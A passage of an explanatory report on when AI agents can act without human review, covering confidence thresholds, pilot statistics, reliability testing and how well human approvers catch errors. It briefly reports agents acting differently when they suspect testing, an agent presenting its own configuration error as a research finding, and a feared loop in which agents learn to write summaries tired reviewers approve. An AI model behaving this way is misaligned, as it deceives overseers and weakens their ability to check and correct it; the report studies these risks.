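4. Test it on the other 375 cases. The policy qualifies only if the evidence supports a success rate of at least 76% with 95% confidence. An estimate that happens to land above 76% isn't enough.

The success rate here combines the agent's results with the clinicians'. It is the share of cases accepted without review times the agent's success rate on them, plus the share reviewed times the clinicians' success rate. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 handled 70.4% of the test cases without review and got about 84% of them right. The other 29.6% went to clinicians, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. The combined rate was 85.6%, with a lower bound of 82.6%, so the policy qualified.

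Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed the final test with the five-point margin in step 2, and only 46% passed without it. A cut-off chosen to fit one set of cases tends to look better on those cases than on new ones. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) reports the same problem with AI tools for financial documents, where choosing the cut-off with hindsight understated the amount of review a plain tool needed by a factor of about 2.7. Ahuja also found that people have to check everything when a tool states no confidence. Asking the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and 17 of 20 configurations kept the remaining errors within a 1% limit.

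### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

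Two other systems failed for different reasons. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2%, just over the target, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound on its score was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left no workable cut-off, so it qualified only by sending every case to a clinician.

The general finding that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs seems solid, but the exact gap between two systems is much less certain. At a target of 71%, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 needed almost the same amount of review (12.5% and 12.0%), although GPT-5.4 narrowly failed to qualify. In another pair with identical accuracy, Qwen 3.7 Plus was better than MiniMax M3 at ranking its own answers, yet it needed more review (61.9% of cases against 33.9%) because its available cut-offs were too far apart.

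Confidence also wasn't clearly the best way to choose cases. The researchers tried a cruder rule that sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician and applies the cut-off to the rest. On average it needed slightly less review, 48.9% against 53.0%, though they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A retailer might do as well by sending certain kinds of claim to the clerk as by using the agent's confidence.

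How much review is needed also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9% of runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in how it investigated the case, sometimes while still reaching the right verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### The reviewer in READY is an assumption

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues state that they assumed the 90% success rate, and they recalculated the results for other values. The comparison between the two systems depends heavily on this rate.

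| Assumed success rate of clinicians | Cases needing review, Sonnet 5 | Cases needing review, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap is 27 points with mediocre clinicians and almost disappears with perfect ones, so the better the reviewers, the less it matters that an agent sends them the wrong cases.

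The assumption that clinicians are right on 90% of reviewed cases may be too high, but both frozen policies would still qualify if accuracy were somewhat lower. The study's figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 55% of the cases it sent to review. To raise that to 90%, clinicians would have to correct about 78% of its mistakes without changing any right answers to wrong ones. That is more than the refund clerk's 60%, and on cases that are probably harder than average. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that people overseeing a programming agent were often highly confident while missing its hidden defects. However, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if clinicians were right 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4's if they were right 80.5% of the time. Clinicians who caught 60% of mistakes would be right on about 82% of these cases, enough for both.

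Scale AI sells evaluation, so it gains if companies decide they can't judge from public benchmarks whether an agent is ready. But the paper reports results that weaken its case, including the crude rule that did as well as the main method, and the testbed is open, so others can check the approach. Scale AI's interest in the result is a better reason to repeat the study on other kinds of work than to dismiss it.

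READY also leaves the choice of target to the deployer. A 76% target permits up to 24 wrong audits in 100, while the refund agent's threshold permits one serious failure in 1,500. Confirming a rate that low would take far more than 375 test cases. The framework also allows a limit on CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases, but the clinical study didn't use one, and the worst 1% of 375 cases is only about four. For samples that small, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting that the evidence is insufficient and leaving the limit unchanged.

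## What a pilot run can and cannot show

Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent for some weeks with the clerk checking every draft, and nobody finds a serious failure. The manager concludes that the agent can now pay refunds alone. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The trial included enough refunds for a serious failure to show up.
2. Those refunds resembled the ones the agent will handle later.
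3. Somebody noticed every serious failure that happened.
4. The agent that works alone will be the same as the agent that passed.

If a clerk catches 60% of serious failures, the premise that the clerk will notice them is already false. But a pilot can mislead even when the clerk notices every failure, so we assume for now that the clerk does.

### The rule of three

As before, p is the chance that one refund is a serious failure. Suppose that failures are independent. The chance of getting through n refunds without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The retailer wants to rule out any p so high that a clean trial would have been a fluke. If a fluke is something with less than a 5% chance, the retailer can rule out every p for which

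(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The retailer can therefore rule out every failure rate above roughly

3 / n.

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

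The refund agent's threshold is 1 in 1,500, so it needs about 4,500 failure-free refunds, or two weeks of work. If one serious failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the agent needs about 7,100 refunds. The table gives the trial length for different numbers of failures. In every row, an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,500 has a 5% chance of passing.

| Serious failures allowed | Refunds needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
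|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 22% | 64% |
| 1 | 7,100 | 32% | 84% |
| 2 | 9,400 | 39% | 93% |
| 5 | 15,800 | 57% | 99% |

An agent more than six times safer than the threshold still fails the shortest trial 36% of the time, but it would usually pass a longer trial that allows a few failures. The retailer has to choose the trial's length and the number of failures allowed before it starts. If it plans for 4,500 refunds, sees one failure and then extends the trial to 7,100, an agent at the threshold gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

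The trial is cheap for this agent, since 4,500 reviews at $2 each cost $9,000, less than two serious failures would. Time can be a bigger problem than cost. Refunds for lost parcels, with losses capped at $50, have a threshold of 1 in 15, so about 45 clean refunds are enough. Refunds to large business accounts have a threshold of 1 in 6,000, so the trial needs 18,000 clean refunds. If only 200 refunds a month go to those accounts, that takes seven and a half years.

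### Failures too rare to test for

Safety engineers met this limit long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

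t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A clean record therefore has only a one-half chance of lasting as long again. After 4,500 refunds without a failure, the retailer should give the agent a 31% chance of getting through a month of 10,000 without one. This is consistent with the rule of three, though it sounds more pessimistic, because by the same calculation the retailer can be 95% sure after n clean refunds that the failure rate is below 3/n.

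A civil airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Its software would need to run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have an even chance of lasting another billion. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) describes how requirements of this size prompted its two authors' earlier paper.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about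 500 years for the same fleet. By comparison, Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

Failures in most business tasks are common enough to test for. Kalra and Paddock found that the same fleet could complete the failure-free test for reported crashes in a month, because crashes are much more common than deaths. Refund fraud at 1 in 1,500 is also common enough to test for. But estimating a failure rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a threshold. By their formula, estimating the refund agent's failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. At the threshold rate of 1 in 1,500, that would take about 144,000 refunds and more than 14 months.

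A pilot run cannot show that an agent exposes every customer's bank details less often than one month in 1,000. That would take 3,000 months without an exposure, or 250 years.

### What earlier evidence adds

A retailer usually has some earlier evidence about an agent, which can shorten the trial. Suppose the vendor's refund agents are either good, failing seriously once in 10,000 refunds, or bad, failing seriously once in 500. If the retailer has reason to think that 90% are good, 1,000 refunds without a serious failure cut the chance that it has a bad one from 10% to under 2%. If it had instead thought that half were good, the same result would leave a 13% chance.

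The 90% is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product also succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer who starts out ignorant. Eight good refund agents in a row would give 90%. That only holds if the ninth agent resembles the first eight, and the two point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Two refund agents that share a model but have different tools may be less similar than they appear.

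Earlier evidence also can't fully make up for a short test. In one of their examples, an engineer wants even odds that a system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The engineer essentially has to believe the system will last that long before the test begins, and a clean test changes that belief very little.

Limiting how much a failure can cost, as the $50 cap on lost parcels does, is a safer way to shorten the trial because the retailer can check a cap without trusting anyone's record.

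### Errors that compound

Some organizations test an agent one step at a time, which makes it look more reliable than it is. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The refund agent takes only four steps, but at 99% per step it would still make an error in about one refund in 25. If every error led to a serious failure, each step could fail at most once in 6,000 times to keep serious failures within 1 in 1,500 refunds.

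Real steps are rarely independent, and the effect can go either way:

- **The agent catches its own mistakes.** If it notices and repairs half of them, 50 steps succeed 78% of the time.
- **Errors bunch together on hard tasks.** In the extreme case, the agent gets every step right on 99% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. It still scores 99% per step, but it also completes 99% of tasks.
- **Early steps spoil later ones.** An agent that reads the wrong order in step one will check the wrong policy in step two. If accuracy falls to 97% in the second half of a 50-step task, only 36% of tasks succeed.

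The multiplication is therefore a reason to run whole tasks, not a substitute for it.

Independence also fails when one agent checks another. Suppose two agents each miss one fraud in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same fraud once in 10,000. But suppose all the misses fall on the hardest tenth of frauds, where each agent independently misses one in 10. Both then miss one fraud in 1,000, ten times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same job. Even when the teams had no contact, an input that one program got wrong was probably difficult, so the other program was more likely to get it wrong too.

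### Trials that differ from later use

The calculations so far assume that the pilot is a random sample of the agent's later work, but it rarely is. Teams tend to start an agent on simple cases, which is a sensible precaution but makes the pilot weaker evidence of how the agent will perform later.

Suppose the retailer leaves the 1,200 monthly refunds on foreign-currency orders out of the pilot, and the agent fails seriously on one in 20,000 domestic refunds and one in 100 foreign ones. The agent has an 80% chance of completing 4,500 domestic refunds without a serious failure. Once it handles all refunds, it fails seriously about 12 times a month, or once in 800 refunds, which is nearly twice the threshold. If the retailer had instead drawn the 4,500 pilot refunds at random from all orders, the agent would have had less than a 1% chance of passing.

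Random sampling can still miss rare inputs. A situation that comes up once in 5,000 refunds has a 41% chance of never appearing in a trial of 4,500. Some situations are also seasonal, so a pilot in March contains no Christmas returns, however many refunds it covers. The retailer should write test cases for the rare situations it thinks of, but the ones it doesn't think of stay untested.

Hostile users are even harder to account for in a pilot, because a fraudster who finds a message that fools the agent will send it again and may tell others. Suppose only one refund request in 10,000 contains such a message during the pilot, so the pilot will probably miss it. If 100 people learn the trick the following month, the retailer loses $500,000. The pilot's figure was accurate when the retailer measured it, but attackers then changed the rate. The retailer needs testers to try to defraud the agent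 before real fraudsters do. If the testers fail, that is encouraging, but it doesn't give the retailer a failure rate.

Finally, an agent may act differently because it suspects a test, as in the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite. More trials don't solve this problem. If the agent behaves well only when it believes someone is watching, 4,500 supervised refunds don't show how it will handle unsupervised ones.

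A pilot on real claims avoids the obvious clues that can reveal an artificial test, such as made-up customers and suspiciously tidy records. But the retailer can easily reveal that a person will check the agent's work, for example by mentioning a pilot in its instructions or giving its refund tool a name like "submit for approval". It would be better to give the agent the same instructions and payment tool at all times, and let separate software decide which payments go to the clerk. The retailer can then compare the reviewed refunds with a later audit of the unreviewed ones. A large difference would suggest that the agent acts differently when it expects a review, though a change in the claims could also cause it.

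### Updates and repairs

A pilot provides evidence about the version of the agent that was tested. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, or the retailer rewrites the instructions or connects a new tool, the strict count of clean refunds restarts at zero.

Repairs during the pilot cause the same problem. Suppose the clerk finds a serious failure at refund 3,000. The retailer rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent it, carries on to refund 4,500 and declares the trial complete. The new version has handled only 1,500 refunds without a serious failure, enough to rule out failure rates above 1 in 500. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair other than running the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

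Repairs also bring less and less improvement. In test data from a command and control system, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the ones that remain take longer to appear.

Starting the pilot over after every change of wording would be excessive, and few companies would do it. Instead, the retailer can save the claims from the pilot and run the new version on all of them. If the decision changes on 60 of 4,500 claims, a person can read those 60. This finds errors the update introduced in kinds of claims the retailer has already seen, but it can't show how the new version handles new kinds of fraud. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a while, so the retailer can at least choose when to test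 again.

### Testing reliability directly

A pilot usually runs each task once, in one form, when everything is working. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested what happens when those conditions change. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests a general assistant on tasks such as finding facts on the web and working with files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated airline's customers. They left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

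Each agent did each task five times. It also did the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that failed 20% of the time. The researchers used the results to calculate 12 metrics in four categories.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same | Success varied from run to run in every model, and agents chose similar actions but changed the order |
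| Robustness (3) | How much success drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to wording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched success rates better in newer models, but separated successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
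| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

The consistency result is the most relevant to pilots. For each task, the group takes the share of runs that succeed, p, and scores the agent (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Two agents could both succeed 60% of the time, one because it handles the same 60% of claims every time and the other because it has a 60% chance on each claim. The retailer could give the first agent the claims it can handle, but the second might fail next week on a claim it handled in the pilot.

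Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups. Over 24 months of model releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The researchers report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters, as Lonkar argues above.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It doesn't cover Claude Fable or Mythos, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, and stronger models may well be more consistent. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs of every task would score 0.96 on consistency, compared with 0.64 for one that succeeds on 90%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but argue that current models are too far from perfect for this to matter. That was fair for the models they tested, but may be less so for the latest models on simple tasks.

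The study also used one agent design per benchmark and a language model to judge safety, and it left out deliberate attacks. It is too small to show whether a model meets a threshold of 1 in 1,500. Even if a model made no serious mistake in 130 runs of τ-bench (26 tasks, five times each), that would only exclude rates above 1 in 43, by the rule of three. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, so the real limit would be weaker. But a retailer can copy the method. Running 200 saved claims five times each, with some rewordings, takes little of the clerk's time and would show whether the agent's successes are stable.

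### What pilots find that benchmarks miss

Despite these weaknesses, a pilot is the best informal evidence a deployer can collect before giving an agent autonomy, because it tests the agent on the deployer's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for example, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Two of the six lead Epoch's own index of benchmarks, so a buyer who looked only at the index would not have known that they fell short of that standard.

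*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same test, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. The agent set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark that checks only final answers would have marked some tasks wrong without revealing this mistake, but someone who knows the job can see that the agent mistook its own error for a discovery and might do so again.

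The test also showed that Epoch could delegate some of its basic chart-making. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

Epoch's tasks involve more judgment than most refunds do, so its scores are weak evidence of how a refund agent would perform. The scores also measure how much of a grading rubric an agent met, not how many tasks it completed. The two leaders in the earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. The argument for testing on real work doesn't depend on the exact scores. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which describes a still earlier attempt with three tasks, argues that such tests are underrated because benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks. VentureBeat's finding that 61% of organizations testing before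 release had seen an agent pass and then fail a customer also supports testing on real work.

Pilots are also much better for rejecting agents than for approving them, because a short pilot can settle the question only if it goes badly. If the refund agent fails seriously once in 100 refunds, a trial of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one serious failure. If there were two in the first 300 refunds, the retailer could stop there and skip the other 4,200, because an agent at the threshold would fail that often less than 2% of the time.

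### Shadow running and staged rollout

Companies can get more out of a pilot through shadow running, in which the agent works on real claims alongside the clerk but its decisions have no effect. The clerk decides each claim without seeing the agent's decision, and someone reviews the claims on which they disagree. This lets the retailer test the agent on real claims without risk to customers, and the clerk can't simply go along with the agent.

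Shadow running has two main gaps. When the agent and the clerk make the same mistake, comparing their decisions doesn't reveal it. The agent also never deals with the consequences of its decisions. If the agent would have refused a refund that the clerk paid, the retailer doesn't find out how it would have handled the customer's angry reply.

A staged rollout fills the second gap by letting the agent act alone on a small share of the work and increasing that share if things go well. The work in each share should be chosen at random, or the early stages will consist of easy cases. Suppose the retailer spends a month at each stage. The table counts only the refunds the agent pays without review, which is the right count if the retailer suspects the agent behaves differently when someone is watching.

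| Share of refunds without review | Refunds that month | Rates ruled out so far if none fails | Expected serious failures if the true rate is 1 in 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Above 1 in 33 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1,000 | Above 1 in 370 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 5,000 | Above 1 in 2,000 | 33 |
| 100% | 10,000 | Above 1 in 5,400 | 67 |

An agent ten times worse than the threshold would almost certainly fail at least once during the second month. If the retailer learned of the first failure immediately and stopped the agent, it would lose about $5,000. An immediate full release would cost it $333,000 in a month. But fraud is often discovered only weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a payment or warehouse staff notice that a parcel never came back. If that takes a month, the retailer could lose more than $33,000 at the 10% stage before it learns of the problem, and more if it has already moved on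 to 50%. Each stage should therefore last longer than it usually takes to discover a failure.

The retailer can also introduce updates in stages, sending 1% of refunds to the new version while the old one handles the rest. Kalra and Paddock similarly thought that pilot studies might be an essential step before wider use of self-driving cars, since nobody could prove the cars safe before release. Developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability in those pilots. However, stages don't protect against the agent that exposes every customer's bank details, since it could do so during its first 100 refunds.

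## Human checkpoints as safeguard and as evidence

A human checkpoint is both a safeguard and a source of evidence, since the retailer uses the clerk's record of approvals and rejections to decide whether it still needs the clerk. That record leaves out any failure the clerk doesn't notice. The pilot calculations assumed that the clerk notices every serious failure, and the results change a lot without that assumption.

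### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the clerk catches 60% of serious failures. If p is the chance that a refund is a serious failure, the chance that the clerk records one is 0.6 × p. After 4,500 refunds without a recorded failure, the rule of three puts 0.6 × p below 1 in 1,500. Dividing by 0.6 puts p below 1 in 900.

The retailer wanted a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,500 refunds, so its pilot was too short. An agent that works alone and fails once in 900 refunds costs the retailer about $56,000 a month, compared with $33,000 for one that fails once in 1,500. In general, n refunds without a recorded failure rule out failure rates above 3 / (n × d), where d is the share of failures that reviewers catch.

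| Catch rate | Failure rate that 4,500 clean refunds support | Clean refunds needed to support 1 in 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 60% | 1 in 900 | 7,500 |
| 20% | 1 in 300 | 22,500 |
| 5% | 1 in 75 | 90,000 |

Some failures the clerk missed are discovered weeks later. If the retailer eventually learns of half of them, it will know of about 80% of all failures, and 4,500 clean refunds will support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,200. Later discovery helps with fraud, but nobody may ever report that the agent gave an address to the wrong person.

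### How poor review justifies its own removal

Under the threshold formula, c / (d × L), the retailer can drop a poor check sooner than a good one. If the catch rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 500, although the agent has not improved.

Take an agent that fails seriously once in 600 refunds, or about 17 times a month.

| Arrangement | Failures the clerk records | Failures that get through | Monthly cost of reviews and losses |
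|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who catches 60% | 10 | 6.7 | $53,000 |
| Clerk who catches 20% | 3.3 | 13.3 | $87,000 |
| No clerk | None | 16.7 | $83,000 |

With the attentive clerk, the agent is far above the threshold, so the retailer keeps the review. If the clerk gets bored, recorded failures fall from ten a month to about three, and it looks as if the agent has improved. Under the formula, the retailer should now drop the review. Doing so would save $3,000 a month, but making the clerk attentive again would save over $33,000 a month.

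Measuring the clerk's catch rate, d, and using the true figure throughout doesn't solve the problem. The retailer needs evidence that p is below c / (d × L), and a clean record shows that p is below 3 / (n × d). Because d cancels out, the retailer needs at least 3L / c, or 7,500, clean refunds regardless of the catch rate. The agent above has less than a 0.1% chance of producing that record under the attentive clerk, but an 8% chance under the bored clerk and a 54% chance under a clerk who catches 5% of errors.

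The retailer should instead use two catch rates. It should set the threshold using the rate a good check could achieve. If that is 60%, the threshold stays at 1 in 1,500. It should interpret the record using the rate its own clerk achieved. With the bored clerk, it would need 22,500 clean refunds, so it would probably do better to fix the review first.

### How many bad actions reviewers catch

The largest body of evidence on real approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

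Neither figure shows that users were careless. If an agent rarely proposes anything bad, an attentive user will approve nearly everything too. A perfect clerk would approve more than 99.9% of drafts from an agent that fails once in 1,500 refunds and makes no other mistakes. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than prompts. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

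A controlled test gives much better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

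If a refund clerk caught only 13.6% of serious failures, 4,500 clean refunds would be evidence only that the serious failure rate is below about 1 in 200. However, the testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose, so engineers may be more careful with their own systems. The people who had answered 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic published the test to support a product change that lets its agent work longer without interruption. Automated checks now replace some human approvals, but they also miss some dangerous actions.

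People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 Americans from outside the software industry a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones, almost exactly the catch rate assumed for the refund clerk.

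Several differences probably explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were bad, each came with a plain description, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers each met one dangerous command among many routine ones. A clerk who handles 10,000 drafts a month reads about 450 a working day. If the agent fails once in 1,500 refunds, the clerk sees a serious failure every three or four days. Serious failures are rare in the clerk's job, as they were for the testers, so 60% may be too high.

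The catch rate also depends on the kind of failure. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 12 let it read private messages. An average catch rate for the refund clerk could likewise hide a high rate for duplicate claims and a very low one for faked photographs.

Yan also tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved an unnecessary action of a kind they had said, before the simulation, that the assistant should never take. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action, yet it reported feeling just as much in control,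 so a clerk's confidence in the review is poor evidence of the catch rate.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The sample came partly from professional contacts and social media, and the survey relied on self-assessment by people who may not notice or admit how little they read, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

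Some approvals would fail even with a careful reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear, such as when it named a script without showing what the script would do. The refund clerk has the same problem if a draft shows only a name and an amount. These reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

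### Automation bias, approval fatigue and skill loss

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why people are poor at checking an agent's decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes it worse, because people agree with a decision more readily if they see it before forming their own view. A clerk who opens a draft marked "refund $180, item damaged" starts from the agent's answer and looks for a reason to object.

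Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each routine request leaves less of it for the dangerous one. By that reasoning, an agent that asks for approval 500 times a day may be less safe than one that asks five times. The paper's results come from modeling, not from observing people, but they are consistent with the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

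The third problem, loss of skill, develops more slowly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and taking over usually means handling an unusual fault, which takes more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The refund clerk may recognize a false damage claim after years of deciding claims by hand, but a successor who has only approved drafts may not. The catch rate could therefore fall through staff turnover alone.

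Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't spend more than about half an hour watching a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a clerk can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

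The record itself can make these effects worse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. If a clerk does the same after a clean month, they will catch a smaller share of the errors, which makes the next month look cleaner. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a second loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If a vendor treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agents on them, an agent could learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve.

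Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for short-term lapses is strong, but the evidence for lasting harm is much thinner, resting on early studies of AI users, developers' own accounts and analogies with older kinds of automation. They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorize an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This doesn't rule out adaptation, and there is some evidence that experienced users have already changed how they supervise agents.

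### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's study of autonomy in Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

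Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and intervening rather than approving each step. It argues that what matters is whether a person can step in, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. If this is right, a falling catch rate at the approval prompt matters less, because users also catch problems while watching the agent work.

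The interruption rates give this argument only modest support, mainly because they measure how often users stepped in, not how many serious failures they stopped or missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves (7% each), or the requirements had changed (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented serious harm, but the categories don't separate those from ordinary guidance.

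The increase from 5% to 9% may also overstate the change in users' behavior. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can reject the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. The users at each stage also differ. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

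A falling rate of intervention can also look like good news. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reads this as a sign that its staff were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results. That interpretation is reasonable because Anthropic measured success separately. Without such a measure, a deployer can't tell whether more interruptions mean better oversight or a worse agent.

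Interviews suggest that people watch agents less than the argument requires. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them explain in their own words what oversight meant. The researchers then grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight:

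- **Control in advance**, such as listing files that the agent may never delete.
- **Planning together**, in which the developer and the agent agree on an approach and split the job into small pieces.
- **Monitoring during the work**, such as reading the agent's log and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- **Review afterwards**, such as reading the changed code or running tests.

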